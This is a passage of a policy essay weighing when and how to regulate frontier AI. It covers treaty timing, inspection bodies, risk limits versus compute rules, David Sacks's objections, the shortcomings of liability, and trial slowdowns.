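Under the Bristol forecast's main estimate, enforcement of a treaty like CHARTS would begin more than halfway through a ten-year window, leaving four and a half to five years to find out what didn't work. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but three years later they decided to phase them out.

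An inspection body can also start work before a treaty gives it its main task. The International Atomic Energy Agency existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now relies on its inspectors. An AI agency could begin by testing models and investigating accidents in countries that volunteer, and take on enforcement later.

A longer window makes rules that take practice more practical. The AI Futures Project thinks risk limits are hard to run well because assessors must estimate the chance of something that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low figure. A hostile government could also use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a fixed share of computing power is cruder, but it applies to everyone equally and an auditor can check it. With a decade, governments could start with the cruder rule, run risk assessments alongside it for several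 years, and switch to risk limits only if the assessors proved reliable. With months, they would have to choose one system without testing it first.

### The case against acting early

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, is the most prominent opponent of the 2026 proposals. According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had orchestrated the Anthropic researcher's resignation that helped set off the debate.

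Some supporters of regulation share part of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Investors did not seem to think Anthropic's voluntary wait would cost it much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though they had fallen the week before.

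A company's self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of its proposal, but a weaker reason to reject preparation altogether. The Institute for Progress says early policies should avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, whereas expensive paperwork would burden small companies most. Regulatory capture is a greater danger if officials know less than the companies they regulate, which is a reason to build the government's expertise early.

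Sacks wants the companies to slow down on their own, with product liability making developers pay for the harm they cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with having regulators approve models in advance, and notes that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December. Liability has the advantage that officials don't have to guess which technology will prove dangerous.

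Liability works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would therefore gain, on average, by taking the risk for a profit of $20 billion. If people permanently lost control of AI, no court could make the company pay at all.

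Rules written too early may also target the wrong activity. In 2023, CHARTS focused on large training runs. By 2026, many proposals focused on companies using existing models to automate their research, which a limit on training runs might not have restricted. Slowing development also has drawbacks, including later medical treatments and less economic growth. The Institute for Progress accepts that even full automation of AI research might only maintain the current rate of progress, in which case a slowdown would have gained little.

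It favours measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small, such as better cybersecurity and a government that can test AI models. It also warns that waiting could lead to worse rules. After a serious accident, politicians under pressure might adopt crude measures such as a recently proposed ban on data centres, which would slow safety research along with other AI work.

Politicians have not yet chosen between these views. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei after his September essay, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

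Even people who expect a fast takeoff disagree about how soon to slow down. Some members of the AI Futures Project think that slowing AI development sharply today would clearly be good, while others think it would help only slightly, if at all. An early slowdown would mostly delay the Automated Coder milestone and do less to lengthen the takeoff after it, and it could shrink the American lead. But a government that plans to wait for the milestone might change its mind, or might still be arguing over whether AI had reached it when AI passed more dangerous ones. All the members therefore favour moderate trial slowdowns now, so that officials don't have to learn how to run one during takeoff.
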